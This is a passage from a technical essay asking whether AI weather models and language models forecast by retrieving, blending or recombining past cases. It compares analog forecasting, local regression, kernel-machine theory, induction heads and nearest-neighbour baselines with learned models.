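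Closer analogs also add little forecast time. If small errors double every 2.5 days, halving the initial distance extends the forecast by 2.5 days. At dimension 20, halving the distance takes a million times as much data, so doubling the library adds only about three hours.

AI weather models can't be simply replaying whole global states from the past. By Lorenz's estimate, even the luckiest pair in forty years of data would differ by more than half the average difference, and the best match for an ordinary day would be worse. A forecast that starts so far from today's weather couldn't rival a physics-based model's forecast for the next day. Blending whole states fails for much the same reason, because averaging such different maps flattens highs and lows that lie in different places. Lorenz observed the shortage of analogs, so the argument doesn't require knowing the atmosphere's exact dimension.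 But it applies only to matching whole maps, and forecasters have found several ways to avoid that.

### Ways to manage with less data

**Smaller regions.** In 1989 van den Dool tried to forecast the height of the 500 hPa surface at one point over West Virginia, 12 hours ahead. Distant weather has little influence over so short a time, so he required a match only within about 900 kilometers of the point. A 15-year library was enough. To beat a forecast of no change, an analog had to differ from the current state by no more than about 40 meters, and the difference averaged 33 meters over 3,000 cases. A few percent of the matches were within observational error.

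When van den Dool averaged five analogs, the typical forecast error over the eastern United States was 52 meters. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.95 with the observed departures from normal and 0.77 with the observed 12-hour changes. The second correlation is a better measure of skill, because a forecast of no change would also get most of the departures right.

He also made a map for eastern North America from separate forecasts at 25 points, each with its own analogs. The map looked like real weather, although the pieces came from different days. He then looked for past matches to the 12-hour forecast maps and used them to forecast another 12 hours ahead. The advantage over a no-change forecast grew.

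Van den Dool's method is a clear example of recombination, and it could produce maps that no past day had shown. It also moved forward in short steps from its own output, as AI weather models do. Short steps make local matching possible, because a forecast that jumped several days at once would have to account for weather from much farther away. So neither a new global map nor a successful stepwise forecast is enough to show that a model has gone beyond retrieval.

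**Combining past states.** Van den Dool also proposed *constructed analogs*. If no past state is close to today's, the forecaster combines several, each with its own weight, so that the combination is as close as possible. The same weights applied to what followed give the forecast. Lorenz's pocket-calculator rule, which squares a number and subtracts 1.9, provides an example. Suppose that the present value is 1.0 and the library holds only 1.1, which led to −0.69, and 1.2, which led to −0.46. Twice the first minus the second matches the present value exactly:

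2 × 1.1 − 1 × 1.2 = 1.0

The forecast is therefore 2 × (−0.69) − 1 × (−0.46) = −0.92. The rule itself gives −0.90.

One weight is negative, so the forecast lies below both recorded outcomes instead of blending them. Using real data, Van den Dool estimated surface weather in the United States from the heights of a pressure surface at the same moment. Constructed analogs did this clearly better than natural ones.

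Forecasters can also match a summary of the state, which has fewer directions. IRI's *CPC Constructed Analogue (CA) Statistical Model*, from a climate research institute at Columbia University, describes how to do this for sea surface temperatures. The method reduces the global temperature map to the five patterns that account for the most variation and takes their strengths over four successive three-month periods. Each state is then 20 numbers, and the forecaster builds a constructed analog for those.

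Under the distance law, the dimension must shrink to a fraction 1 − log K/log L of its earlier value for the K-th analog to be as close as the best one was before. For forty analogs from a library of 10,000 states, this means keeping about 60% of the directions. Dropping the rest loses information, as with the single barometer reading. Coarse-graining also removes directions, which may be one reason AI weather models work with only a few decades of data.

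The last way is to fit a smooth function to the whole record instead of looking for a match. The amount of data needed then depends on how complicated the rule is, not on how often states recur. A linear rule that predicts one quantity from 20 others has 21 constants, so 21 sufficiently different and exact observations determine it. If the same rule holds everywhere, each global map provides thousands of examples of it, and a storm in one ocean can help to predict a storm in another. But good forecasts also depend on choosing the right kind of formula. Lorenz had plenty of data for his linear formulas and got mediocre forecasts, because the true rule wasn't linear.

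### Where the comparison with text breaks down

Most long passages of text are new, so they are as hard to match as whole weather maps. But short sequences recur constantly, as weather patterns do in small regions, and a model could join them into passages that nobody has written.

The comparison is otherwise weak. Weather never repeats exactly, whereas people copy proverbs, song lyrics and license agreements word for word, so replay is easy for some texts, even long ones, and impossible for others. The distance law also requires a distance that shrinks smoothly as the library grows. A count of shared words does not provide one, since a single "not" can reverse what follows. One could instead measure the distance between the lists of numbers that a language model uses internally to represent two sentences, but training produces those numbers, so the measure would already contain much of what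 the model has learned.

Text also has nothing like van den Dool's circle of 900 kilometers. The next word of a detective story may depend on a name that last appeared 5,000 words earlier. A program that matched only the last five words would write plausible phrases, but the story would soon become incoherent. There is too little data for exact replay of most long passages, but a language model might handle distant connections either by a general rule or by some more flexible kind of matching.

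The arithmetic carries over better when a language model receives a series of measurements as its input, because distances between numbers are well defined.

### From averaging analogs to fitting the dynamics

Constructed analogs already look less like retrieval than the original method did. Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2020), in *Using local dynamics to explain analog forecasting of chaotic systems*, show how the original method turns step by step into a model. They compare three ways of using the same analogs. For the pocket-calculator example, where the correct next value is −0.90, the results are as follows:

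| What the forecaster does with the analogs 1.1 and 1.2 | Forecast from 1.0 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the outcomes that followed them | −0.575 | 0.325 |
| Averages the changes that followed them, and adds the result to 1.0 | −0.725 | 0.175 |
| Fits a straight line from analogs to outcomes, and reads it off at 1.0 | −0.92 | 0.02 |

All three are cases of a single formula:

forecast = c + S(x − μ)

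Here x is the present state, μ is the average of the analogs, c is the average of what followed them, and S is a slope, or a matrix of slopes in several dimensions. The forecaster averages outcomes if S is zero, and averages changes if S is one (or the identity matrix). In the third method, called *local linear regression*, the forecaster estimates S from the analogs.

The fitted slope in the example is 2.3. The rule x² − 1.9 has a slope of exactly 2 at x = 1, and the fitted slope would approach 2 if the analogs lay closer to 1. In a system with many variables, the corresponding quantity is the *Jacobian*, a table of how much each future value responds to a small change in each present value. Platzer and colleagues prove that the slopes from local regression approach the Jacobian of the true dynamics as the analogs get closer. A forecaster who looks up past cases and fits a line through them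 therefore approximates the system's law near those cases. Constructed analogs do the same, because they are equivalent to a linear regression, as other researchers had already shown.

Platzer and colleagues tested the proof's limits on two of Lorenz's toy systems. Regression needs at least as many analogs as variables. In one example with eight variables and only nine analogs, ordinary regression got the slopes badly wrong, with a typical error of 2.66. When they predicted each variable from only itself and its four nearest neighbors, the error fell to 0.095. Restricting the match to nearby variables helped for the same reason it helped van den Dool.

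Lorenz's three-variable system from 1963 showed a different limit. Its attractor is almost flat, with a dimension of about 2.06, so the recorded states all lie close to a surface and give almost no information about what would happen to a state pushed off it. The regression estimated the slopes along the surface accurately but could not recover the full Jacobian. The forecasts were still good because the real system never leaves the surface. A predictor that learns only from observed weather may likewise forecast well but be wrong about a state the atmosphere never reaches, such as the one Lorenz's creature would create with its paddle.

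Local regression is still retrieval because it searches a library for every forecast, and it fails if there are no analogs nearby. But like a transition rule, it approximates the law and can predict values outside the recorded range. The practical difference between matching and modeling is the range of states over which a fitted relationship holds. Local regression fits a new line for each forecast and then discards it, whereas a network fits one function for all states. If that function holds only near the training cases, the network has little advantage over the library.

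### A theorem about trained networks

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made a more general argument in 2020, when he proved that any model trained by *gradient descent* is approximately a *kernel machine*. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that reduces its error fastest. A kernel machine stores its training examples and predicts by adding up their contributions, using a function called the kernel to measure how similar each example is to the new case. Domingos concluded that a network's parameters are in effect a superposition of its training examples. If so, all trained networks would seem to be retrieval systems.

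For a model f with parameters w and training examples x₁, …, x_n, the result is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ) dt

The term f₀(x) is the model's prediction for x before training. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how much the prediction for x would change with each parameter, and the integral runs over all of training. Two inputs count as similar if parameter changes that raise the prediction for one also raise it for the other. The number aᵢ reflects how strongly example i pushed the parameters during training.

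The proof uses the fact that the total error is a sum over examples, so each training step is a sum of small parameter changes, one from each example. The change from example xᵢ moves the prediction for x by an amount proportional to ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ). The final prediction is the initial one plus all of these movements.

Domingos assumed that predictions change smoothly with the parameters and that training takes infinitely small steps. Real training takes finite steps, usually on random batches of examples and with further adjustments, so the formula only approximates its result. The numbers aᵢ also depend on the new input x, whereas an ordinary kernel machine uses fixed numbers.

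A more serious objection is that training produces the kernel. Analog forecasters choose a distance measure before they search, whereas K in Domingos's formula depends on the path the parameters took during training and includes everything the network has learned about which cases are alike. If a network had learned the laws of motion, it would treat two storms as similar when those laws apply to them in the same way, and the formula would still describe it as comparing new storms with old ones.

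For the straight line f(x) = wx + v from the discussion of empty descriptions, the gradient with respect to w and v is (x, 1), so the similarity of x and x′ is proportional to xx′ + 1. This gives 101 for 10 and itself, but 1,001 for 10 and 100. A training example at 100 counts as about ten times as similar to 10 as an example at 10 does, which is not what people usually mean by a close match. Gradient descent can find the line y = 2x + 1 from two points, and the result is correct for every x but is still a kernel machine in Domingos's sense.

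The theorem is therefore compatible with both retrieval and a learned rule, and doesn't support one over the other. It is more useful for tracing which training examples influenced a particular prediction, and by how much.

### Attention as weighted averaging

Language models contain a component that resembles analog forecasting more directly. In the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all of them, a step called *attention* lets each position in a text draw on earlier positions. The network computes three lists of numbers for every position j, called the query qⱼ, the key kⱼ and the value vⱼ. The output at position i is

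Σⱼ pᵢⱼ vⱼ, where pᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √m)

Here m is the length of the query and key lists. The weights pᵢⱼ are positive and add up to one, so the result is a weighted average in which positions with better-matching keys count for more.

One can make the barometer forecast this way. Suppose today's reading has scores of 2 with day B, 1 with D and 0 with C. The weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Blending the pressures that followed those days (998, 1001 and 1010 hPa) with these weights gives a forecast of 999.8 hPa.

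In a language model, however, attention averages material from the input text and does not search the training data. It could copy a name from the previous page, but it could not by itself look up a training document. The network also learns how to compute the queries, keys and values, so the measure of similarity is again learned. Further layers transform each average, and a stack of layers can produce outputs that no single average could. The formula shows that transformers are well equipped to retrieve from their input, but the learned parameters determine whether they use attention to copy earlier text or as one step in applying a rule.

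### New images from old patches

In 2024, Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli proposed a more specific retrieval account of *diffusion models*, which generate images. During training, a diffusion model learns to remove random noise added to images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

A mathematically perfect version of this procedure, trained on a finite collection of images, would be useless because it would only reproduce them. Given a noisy image, the best guess at the clean one is an average of all the training images, weighted toward those closest to the noisy image. As the noise falls, a single training image gets nearly all the weight, and the model reproduces it. Real diffusion models produce images that are not in the collection, so something must keep them from the perfect solution.

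Kamb and Ganguli traced this to the design of *convolutional* networks, which change each pixel based only on a small patch around it and apply the same procedure everywhere in the image. They worked out the best possible way to remove noise under these two restrictions. It compares the patch around each pixel with patches from anywhere in any training image, and averages the centers of those that match. Different parts of the new image then follow different training images, so the result is a mosaic that no training image contains.

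They tested this by giving the same starting noise to their formula and to trained networks. For small convolutional networks on standard sets of small pictures, the formula typically accounted for 90% or more of the variation among the pixels of the network's output. The formula also reproduced the extra limbs and fingers common in image generators, which arise when each patch is plausible but nothing coordinates the whole.

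Nothing in the formula can be adjusted to fit what the pictures show, and it predicts particular outputs that could easily have been different. That makes it much better evidence for recombination than Domingos's theorem is for retrieval in general. For networks that also used attention, the formula accounted for only about three quarters of the variation. It leaves out the connections that attention makes between distant parts of an image, and language models rely on such connections throughout.

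Van den Dool's 25-point map was a mosaic of the same kind, except that he matched each region only with its own past. If an AI weather model worked by local matching, it could forecast a global map unlike any on record, as long as each patch resembled something in the training data. It could even forecast a storm in a region that had never had one. But it should fail where a patch is new, such as at the center of a storm stronger than any it had trained on.

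## How learned models compare with systems that really retrieve

If a learned model only matches past cases, a program built to do just that should forecast about as well from the same data. Researchers have written such programs for physical systems, weather and text. Their scores serve as *baselines*, which a learned model has to beat before we need more than matching to explain its success.

### Copying from the input

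Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, tested *time-series foundation models*. These are neural networks that developers train on hundreds of billions of measurements from many fields. Given a stretch of a new series, called the *context*, such a model predicts how the series continues, without further training. Zhang and Gilpin compared these models with an algorithm that needs no training at all:

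1. Take the last D values of the context.
2. Compare them with every earlier stretch of D values, leaving out the most recent ones, and find the stretch at the smallest straight-line distance.
3. Copy everything that followed that stretch, up to the end of the context.
4. If the forecast needs to be longer, repeat the copied values.

Suppose the context is 3.1, 5.0, 8.7, 4.2, 2.0, 6.1, 3.0, 5.1 and D is 2. The last two values, 3.0 and 5.1, are closest to the first two, so the forecast copies what followed the first two, which is 8.7, 4.2, 2.0, 6.1, 3.0, 5.1, and then repeats from 8.7. This is analog forecasting with the context as the library.

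The main test used 135 simulated chaotic systems, each with three to six variables. Zhang and Gilpin measured time in *Lyapunov times*, where one Lyapunov time is the time a small error takes to grow about 2.7-fold. Each model received 512 points, or about 17 Lyapunov times, and predicted the next 300. Copying had the lowest error, and its forecasts best matched the shape of the true attractors. In a related measurement, its forecasts stayed usable for about 2.2 Lyapunov times, compared with 1.7 for Chronos, the best of the large transformer models, and 1.1 for Google's TimesFM. Copying also needed about a millionth of Chronos's computation.

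The models lost to the copying algorithm in different ways. Chronos, which converts each measurement into a token and is trained like a language model, often copied from the context much as the algorithm does. TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt, a variant of Chronos, tended to flatten out toward the average of the series. Averaging keeps squared errors low when the future is uncertain, but the copying algorithm never averages. Losing to the algorithm therefore doesn't show that a model was copying, though Zhang and Gilpin can fairly say that such a model has arguably not learned the underlying physics.

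Chronos beat copying when the context was short, perhaps because Chronos can continue a local trend that has no earlier match. Zhang and Gilpin also tried four more complex systems. On a simulated turbulent flow, the foundation models Moirai and Time-MoE had mean absolute errors of 0.38 and 0.39 over 50 steps, slightly below the 0.40 for copying. These two also did best on heart recordings when scored by squared error. The differences are small compared with the variation between forecasts. On measurements from electronic circuits, copying had the lowest error, 0.08, followed by Chronos at 0.11.

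More context improves copying at a predictable rate. As with weather analogs, the distance to the best match shrinks as L^(−1/d), where L is the number of points in the context and d is the dimension of the attractor. The error one step ahead shrinks in proportion, so halving it on a two-dimensional attractor takes four times as much context. Across the simulated systems, the measured and predicted exponents had a correlation of about 0.85.

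### Induction heads

Transformers can learn to copy in this way through a circuit called an *induction head*. A head is one of several attention computations that run side by side in a layer. When the input is A B C A B, the circuit makes C more probable as the next token, because C followed B earlier. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how two heads in different layers cooperate:

1. At every position, a head in an early layer adds information about the token just before. The position of C now also carries the information that B preceded it.
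2. At the final B, the induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches keys carrying "preceded by B". The best match is the position of C.
3. The induction head copies the token it finds there, which raises the probability of C.

Without the first step, the query would lead back to the earlier B and not to the token after it.

In small transformers that contain only attention, removing the induction heads weakens the model's ability to learn from its input, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). These heads also appear abruptly during training, just when that ability improves sharply. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) extended the evidence to large language models by scoring every head on how strongly it matched repeated tokens, then disabling the top 1% or 3%. The models became much worse at learning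 a task from a few examples, and their performance on abstract patterns fell close to chance. The matching was "fuzzy", meaning it did not depend on exact repetition.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words or concepts and helps with tasks such as word translation. When they disabled the heads that copy single tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. A language model can therefore retrieve the meaning of an earlier passage without its exact wording.

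Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the induction-head circuit generalizes from the input rather than from the training data. It can complete a repeated sequence of random tokens that no training document contains. The network has learned a general procedure, which is to expect whatever followed the current token last time, and this procedure is a form of retrieval. Evidence that a model copies from its input is therefore not evidence for the approximate retrieval account, which holds that the model reconstructs its answers from training text.

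Zhang and Gilpin suggest that several induction heads working together could match longer stretches, producing context parroting. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, looked for such copying in Chronos's attention. On a perfectly periodic series, the attention concentrated on the matching points in earlier cycles, and the forecast was almost indistinguishable from the truth. On another series, copying made the forecast worse. Chronos also partly anticipated the decline of a steadily shrinking series that offered nothing to copy, so even a model that often parrots has other ways to forecast.

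### Language models that read numbers

Language models trained on ordinary text can also forecast physical systems. In *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's LLaMA-2 up to about a thousand successive values of a system, written as comma-separated numbers, with no instructions. They then compared the model's probabilities for the next value with the correct ones.

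One system was the noisy logistic map, which calculates each new value by multiplying x(1 − x) by 3.9, where x is the present value, and adding a small random disturbance. Without the disturbance, the rule is much like the one Lorenz ran on a calculator. LLaMA-2's predictions became more accurate as the context grew, roughly following a power law. The model predicted both the average next value and how widely the next values would scatter, which depends on the present value.

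The predictions can't have come from stored copies of these series, because a thousand three-digit values can form about 10³⁰⁰⁰ different sequences, while the training text had about 10¹² tokens. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues randomly generated the rules themselves, as tables of the probabilities of moving from one of four states to the next. LLaMA-2's predictions approached those probabilities too.

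But the title claims more than the experiments show. A bigram model, which only counts how often each state followed another in the context, improved with longer context in a similar way. If state 2 led to state 3 in 60 of its last 100 appearances, counting gives a probability of 60% without any governing principle. Copying the single best match would not be enough, because it gives one outcome instead of a probability. Counting is a kind of blending, since it combines many matches, so Zhang and Gilpin's parroting explanation fits the deterministic systems much better than the random ones.

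Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, studied small transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. They trained each transformer on one variable of one system and tested it on a different system. The transformers combined several past values to make up for the variables they could not see. They used more past values when the new system had more dimensions, although they were not given this number. The transformers then estimated how likely the system was to move from each region of its state space to each other region. The error fell with context length at the rate expected of a method that counts such moves.

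Bao and colleagues present this as a strategy beyond parroting. It does more than replay the input, but it still estimates probabilities by counting what followed similar states there. The transformer learns this method of estimation in training and can apply it to systems it has never seen. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes something closer to a transition rule in single-layer transformers trained on the nonlinear systems they had to predict. Attention reconstructed the state from earlier values, and a learned nonlinear function then moved it forward in time.

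### Replies and newer models

The main reply to context parroting came from researchers who had built DynaMix, a small foundation model trained on chaotic and cyclic systems. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, simplified it piece by piece and checked after each step that it still forecast well. They ended with a formula that they call DynaBase:

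forecast = c′ + α(x − c)

Here x is the present state, c is the nearest past state in the context, and c′ is the state that followed c. This is the general formula for analog forecasts with a single analog and slope α. Setting α = 0 copies the old outcome, c′, and setting α = 1 copies the old change, c′ − c. If each state includes enough past values, α = 0 reproduces context parroting exactly. With α above 1, the difference between the present state and its analog grows at each step, as small differences do in a chaotic system.

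Hemmer and colleagues proved that with α = 0 every forecast ends in a repeating cycle, so parroting can't produce lasting chaos. Zhang and Gilpin had acknowledged that their forecasts repeat, but pointed out that a long enough copied stretch has nearly the right statistics. Both are correct, because the proof concerns what eventually happens, and a long context can greatly delay the first repetition.

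In tests on 54 chaotic systems, the best value of α depended on the goal. When Hemmer and colleagues minimized the error one step ahead, α was below 1, closer to parroting. When they instead matched the long-run distribution of states, α was typically about 1.01. The estimated rates of error growth then correlated with the true rates at about 0.90, compared with 0.18 when α was fitted one step ahead. DynaBase generally did better than the far larger foundation models in the comparison. It still searches the context for a nearest neighbor at every step, so it is a form of retrieval, though a better one than parroting.

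DynaMix's attention already gave nearly all the weight to the closest past state, and replacing it with a strict nearest-neighbor search did not reduce performance. This is better evidence of retrieval than an equal score from a separately built retrieval system would be, because Hemmer and colleagues started from the trained network and replaced its parts.

Results from newer foundation models are mixed. *Zero-Shot Long-Term Forecasting in Foundation Models for Non-Autonomous Dynamical Systems* (Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz, November 2026) compared DynaBase with Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 on series with known outside influences. Given recorded body movements as context and a specified next activity, DynaBase produced plausible running and jumping, while Chronos-2 tended to freeze in one pose. On electricity demand, however, TimesFM-3's scaled forecast error was 1.1, against 2.8 for DynaBase.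 A model trained on many real series may have learned regularities that a single context doesn't reveal.

The strongest sign of learning beyond the context comes from Panda, a model that Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained on about 20,000 simulated chaotic systems. They tested it on 9,300 others, derived from equations they had excluded from training. Panda beat Chronos, TimesFM, Time-MoE and DynaMix over the forecast lengths they tested. Spreading the same amount of training data over more systems improved forecasts of unseen systems. Panda also predicted a simulated flame front, although it had trained only on systems with a few variables.

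Replay of training cases would not easily explain this, but context parroting wasn't among the main baselines for Panda, so the comparison doesn't show how much of Panda's advantage a good copying method would have matched. Over the longest forecasts, a version of Chronos trained on the same systems reproduced the attractors slightly better than Panda did. In a test on a simulated food chain, *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) likewise reports that Panda forecast accurately for several cycles and then lost accuracy, while Chronos-2 had limited accuracy even at first.

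### Analog systems in weather and climate

Meteorologists still use analogs where they can avoid matching the whole atmosphere. *Probabilistic Weather Prediction with an Analog Ensemble* (Delle Monache et al., 2013) introduced the *analog ensemble*, which matches forecasts instead of weather. If a physics-based model predicts a wind of 8 meters per second from the west at a station tomorrow, the method finds past occasions when the same model made a similar forecast for that station, equally far ahead, and collects the wind measurements that followed. If most were near 6 meters per second, the model probably overestimates the wind there. The spread of the measurements indicates how uncertain the new forecast is.

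Delle Monache and colleagues tested the method on forecasts of wind and temperature up to two days ahead at 550 stations in the United States. With only 12 to 15 months of past forecasts, it did as well as or better than statistical corrections of a physics-based model, including corrections of a 21-member ensemble. So little data was enough because the method matches a few numbers at one place rather than a global map. The method still relies on the physics-based model to compute how the weather changes, and uses the analogs only to correct the result.

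*Model-analogs* enlarge the library of past states with simulated climates. *Skillful Climate Forecasts of the Tropical Indo-Pacific Ocean Using Model-Analogs* (Ding and colleagues, 2018) used this method to forecast El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. The study searched long existing simulations for months whose sea surface temperatures and sea levels resembled the observed ones, and used what the simulation did next as the forecast. Over leads of 1 to 12 months, these forecasts were about as skillful as those made by running the same climate models forward from observations, and they were better in the eastern equatorial Pacific. The matched states already lie on the simulated climate's attractor, so the forecast avoids the sudden adjustment that ruined Richardson's forecast.

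This result shows that a model can match a retriever's score without retrieving. Analogs equaled the climate models, which calculate from equations instead of looking up old cases. Two methods can tie because both reach the limit of what is predictable, or because most of the test cases are easy for both. Comparing individual forecasts is a better test, because a model that works by retrieval should tend to make the same mistakes as the retriever, as well as reaching the same average score.

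A model that beats a retriever on the same data must be learning something from those data that the retriever misses. This could be a general rule, a better measure of similarity or a way of combining parts of past examples. The result rules out only retrieval with the distance measure, number of analogs and method of combining them that were tested. Ruling out more would require the model to beat better retrievers too.

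Learned similarity measures are one way to build them. *Weather Analogs with a Machine Learning Similarity Metric for Renewable Resource Forecasting* (2021) uses one in analog forecasts for renewable energy. Landsberg, Newman and Barnes (2025), in *AI-Informed Model-Analogs*, trained a network to learn a *mask*, a map of weights showing where two climate states most need to agree. The method works as follows:

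1. The network receives two simulated states and multiplies both by the mask.
2. It uses the remaining difference between them to predict how different the target region will be later, and training adjusts the mask to improve this prediction.
3. To make a forecast, the method applies the finished mask to the current state and to the library, and finds the closest analogs.
4. It averages what happened after them in the target region.

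For forecasts of summer temperatures in the midwestern United States a month ahead, the mask gave extra weight to areas including the central United States and the seas and islands around Indonesia. The library held fields from 19 simulations, each covering 1850 to 2100, and forecasts worked best with about 50 analogs. Landsberg and colleagues measured skill as the improvement over always forecasting the normal temperature. They found that the mask raised skill in mean absolute error by 17% on simulated data and by 51% on ERA5, compared with the other methods tested. They call the gain modest because skill at this range is already low. The mask's advantage over ordinary analogs was larger for more extreme forecasts.

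The network in this system learns only which differences matter, and the forecast still consists of recorded outcomes. An AI weather model could also outperform simple analogs by measuring similarity better, without learning a general rule for how weather changes.

### The missing comparison with AI weather models

No published study appears to have used the same reanalysis to compare analog forecasts for the next few days with those of a leading AI weather model. *WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) introduced a standard test for AI weather models based on ERA5. Its baselines include linear regression, neural networks and physics-based models, but no analog method.

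The closest comparison, *Extreme heatwave sampling and prediction with analog Markov chain* (2023), tests two methods on prolonged heat waves in France and Scandinavia. The first generated possible weather sequences by repeatedly picking an analog of the current state, matched partly on temperature and soil moisture, and moving to the state that followed it. The second used a neural network to estimate the probability of a heat wave directly. The network gave better probabilities when it had hundreds of years of climate simulation to learn from. But it did not forecast the weather step by step, and no AI weather model has hundreds of years of observations.

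Separate tests allow a rough comparison. Van den Dool's 12-hour forecasts of the 500 hPa height, made by averaging five local analogs, had a typical error of 52 meters over the eastern United States. In WeatherBench 2, the successor to Rasp and colleagues' benchmark, GraphCast's error one day ahead is about 4 meters, averaged over the globe. The global figure is lowered by the tropics, where the weather is less changeable than in the eastern United States, and van den Dool had poorer observations. Those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than tenfold.

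A longer library would not close the gap either. If a local match involved only five independent directions, going from van den Dool's 15 years of data to 40 would bring the best analog just 18% closer. It therefore seems unlikely that GraphCast is averaging local outcomes the way van den Dool did. The gap is weaker evidence against GraphCast working like a more capable retriever, such as local regression with a learned distance.

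Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, tested directly whether two AI weather models, Aurora and SFNO, replay their training data. They ran both models for a year and compared the predicted states with the training states. If a model were replaying a stored state, the nearest training state would be much closer than the second nearest, but the two were about equally far away throughout. Five runs that started from different random noise also produced different weather rather than one memorized sequence.

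This is good evidence against replay of whole states, but it doesn't test for blending or recombination. In a system with 20 independent directions, the nearest of many past states is typically about 97% as far away as the second nearest. Any new global map would therefore give a ratio near one, including a map assembled from familiar regional pieces.

A proper test would give the AI model and the analog methods the same ERA5 years, variables and grid, and start all forecasts on the same later dates. The analog methods should include whole-map matching, van den Dool's local matching, local regression and analogs with a learned distance. Repeating the test with 10, 20 and 40 years of data would show whether the AI model improves faster than retrieval does. Sorting the forecasts by how close the best local analog was would be even more informative. Recombination would become the more likely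 explanation if the AI model's advantage disappeared on days with poor local matches, while a larger advantage on those days would favor a transition rule.

### Language models with an added library

Khandelwal and colleagues (2020) carried out a similar comparison for text in *Generalization through Memorization*. Their *nearest-neighbor language model* combines an ordinary language model with a searchable record of text. For every position in the record, it stores the list of numbers by which the language model represents the preceding passage, together with the token that came next. To continue a new passage, it finds the stored passages with the closest lists and gives more weight to the closer ones. The final probability of a token y is

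p(y) = λ · p_retrieved(y) + (1 − λ) · p_model(y)

where λ sets how much the retrieved tokens count.

The standard score is *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing among, so lower is better. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, retrieval lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, although the library held only text the model had already trained on. Evidently the model was not already retrieving from that text as effectively as the search did, because if it had been, adding the search should have made little difference.

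To test whether more memorization could replace retrieval, Khandelwal and colleagues trained a second model until it had memorized the training text almost perfectly. Its predictions for new text were much worse than the original model's, and mixing the two lowered perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for explicit retrieval on the same held-out text. Storing text in parameters is thus a poor substitute for searching it, at least in models of that size.

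Retrieval could also replace some training. A model trained on 100 million tokens and given 3 billion to search reached a lower perplexity (13.73) than a model trained on all 3 billion (15.17). This partly supports the retrieval account, because much of the benefit of more text came from looking it up. But the search relied on the language model's own representation of each passage, so training had already determined which passages counted as similar, as with the learned mask.

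A model can predict text well on average and still reason poorly. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, found that nearest-neighbor language models did well on tasks where recognizing a similar input was enough, but struggled with questions that required combining several facts, even when the search returned the right information. Suppose a question asks for the capital of the country where a certain chemist was born. One stored passage may name the chemist's birthplace and another the capital, but neither needs to resemble the question closely or have the answer as its next token. Some further process has to connect the two facts. An ordinary language model that answers such a question correctly is doing something that this kind of retrieval does badly, though it might still be relying on a collection of shortcuts.

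### How far word counts go

A simpler baseline predicts text from n-gram counts. In *Infini-gram* (2024), Liu, Min and colleagues built an index of 5 trillion tokens that can count sequences of any length. To predict the next token in a passage, their program finds the longest ending of the passage that occurs anywhere in the index and picks the token that most often followed it. This lookup method was right 47% of the time on text written by people, compared with 29% when the program matched only the last four tokens.

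*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) measured how often rules based on n-gram counts match a transformer's top prediction for the next token. The rules could ignore some of the preceding tokens, which made them more flexible than ordinary n-grams. The best-fitting rule matched the top prediction 79% of the time for transformers trained on simple children's stories and 68% of the time for those trained on Wikipedia.

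These figures overstate how well word counts predict a transformer's behavior, because Nguyen chose the best-fitting rule for each passage after seeing the transformer's prediction. A forecaster who consulted several analogs and kept whichever came closest to the actual weather would also look skillful. To explain the transformer's predictions, we would also have to specify in advance which rule applies to each passage. The right rule may depend on the subject, the grammar or an earlier statement, so choosing it could require much of the processing that the counts were supposed to replace.

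Two predictors that agree on most tokens can also produce very different texts. If they agreed on each token independently with a probability of 79%, they would agree on all 20 tokens of a sentence less than 1% of the time. In practice agreement isn't independent, because names and stock phrases are easy for both to predict and other words are not. But the tokens on which they differ can be the most important ones. In the sentence "The total cost is 4,731 dollars", word counts may predict nearly everything except the number, which is the only part that requires a calculation.

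## How AI weather models forecast events missing from their training

A forecaster who can only reuse past weather will have trouble with weather unlike any of it. Researchers can test AI weather models for the same problem by deleting certain events from the training data and retraining the model, or by waiting for real weather to break a record. Deletion gives them more control because they know exactly what is missing.

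In an early test from 2019, Scher and Messori trained a neural network on Lorenz's 1963 three-variable system. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), by Messori, Lau and colleagues, reports that the network reproduced the system's attractor almost perfectly when trained on all of it, but predicted very poorly in a part removed from the training data. The same three equations govern the whole attractor, so a network that had learned them would not have needed examples from the missing part.

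### Removing the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a deletion test with real weather in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the record does not contain one. They trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model that takes much less computation to train than GraphCast, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015.

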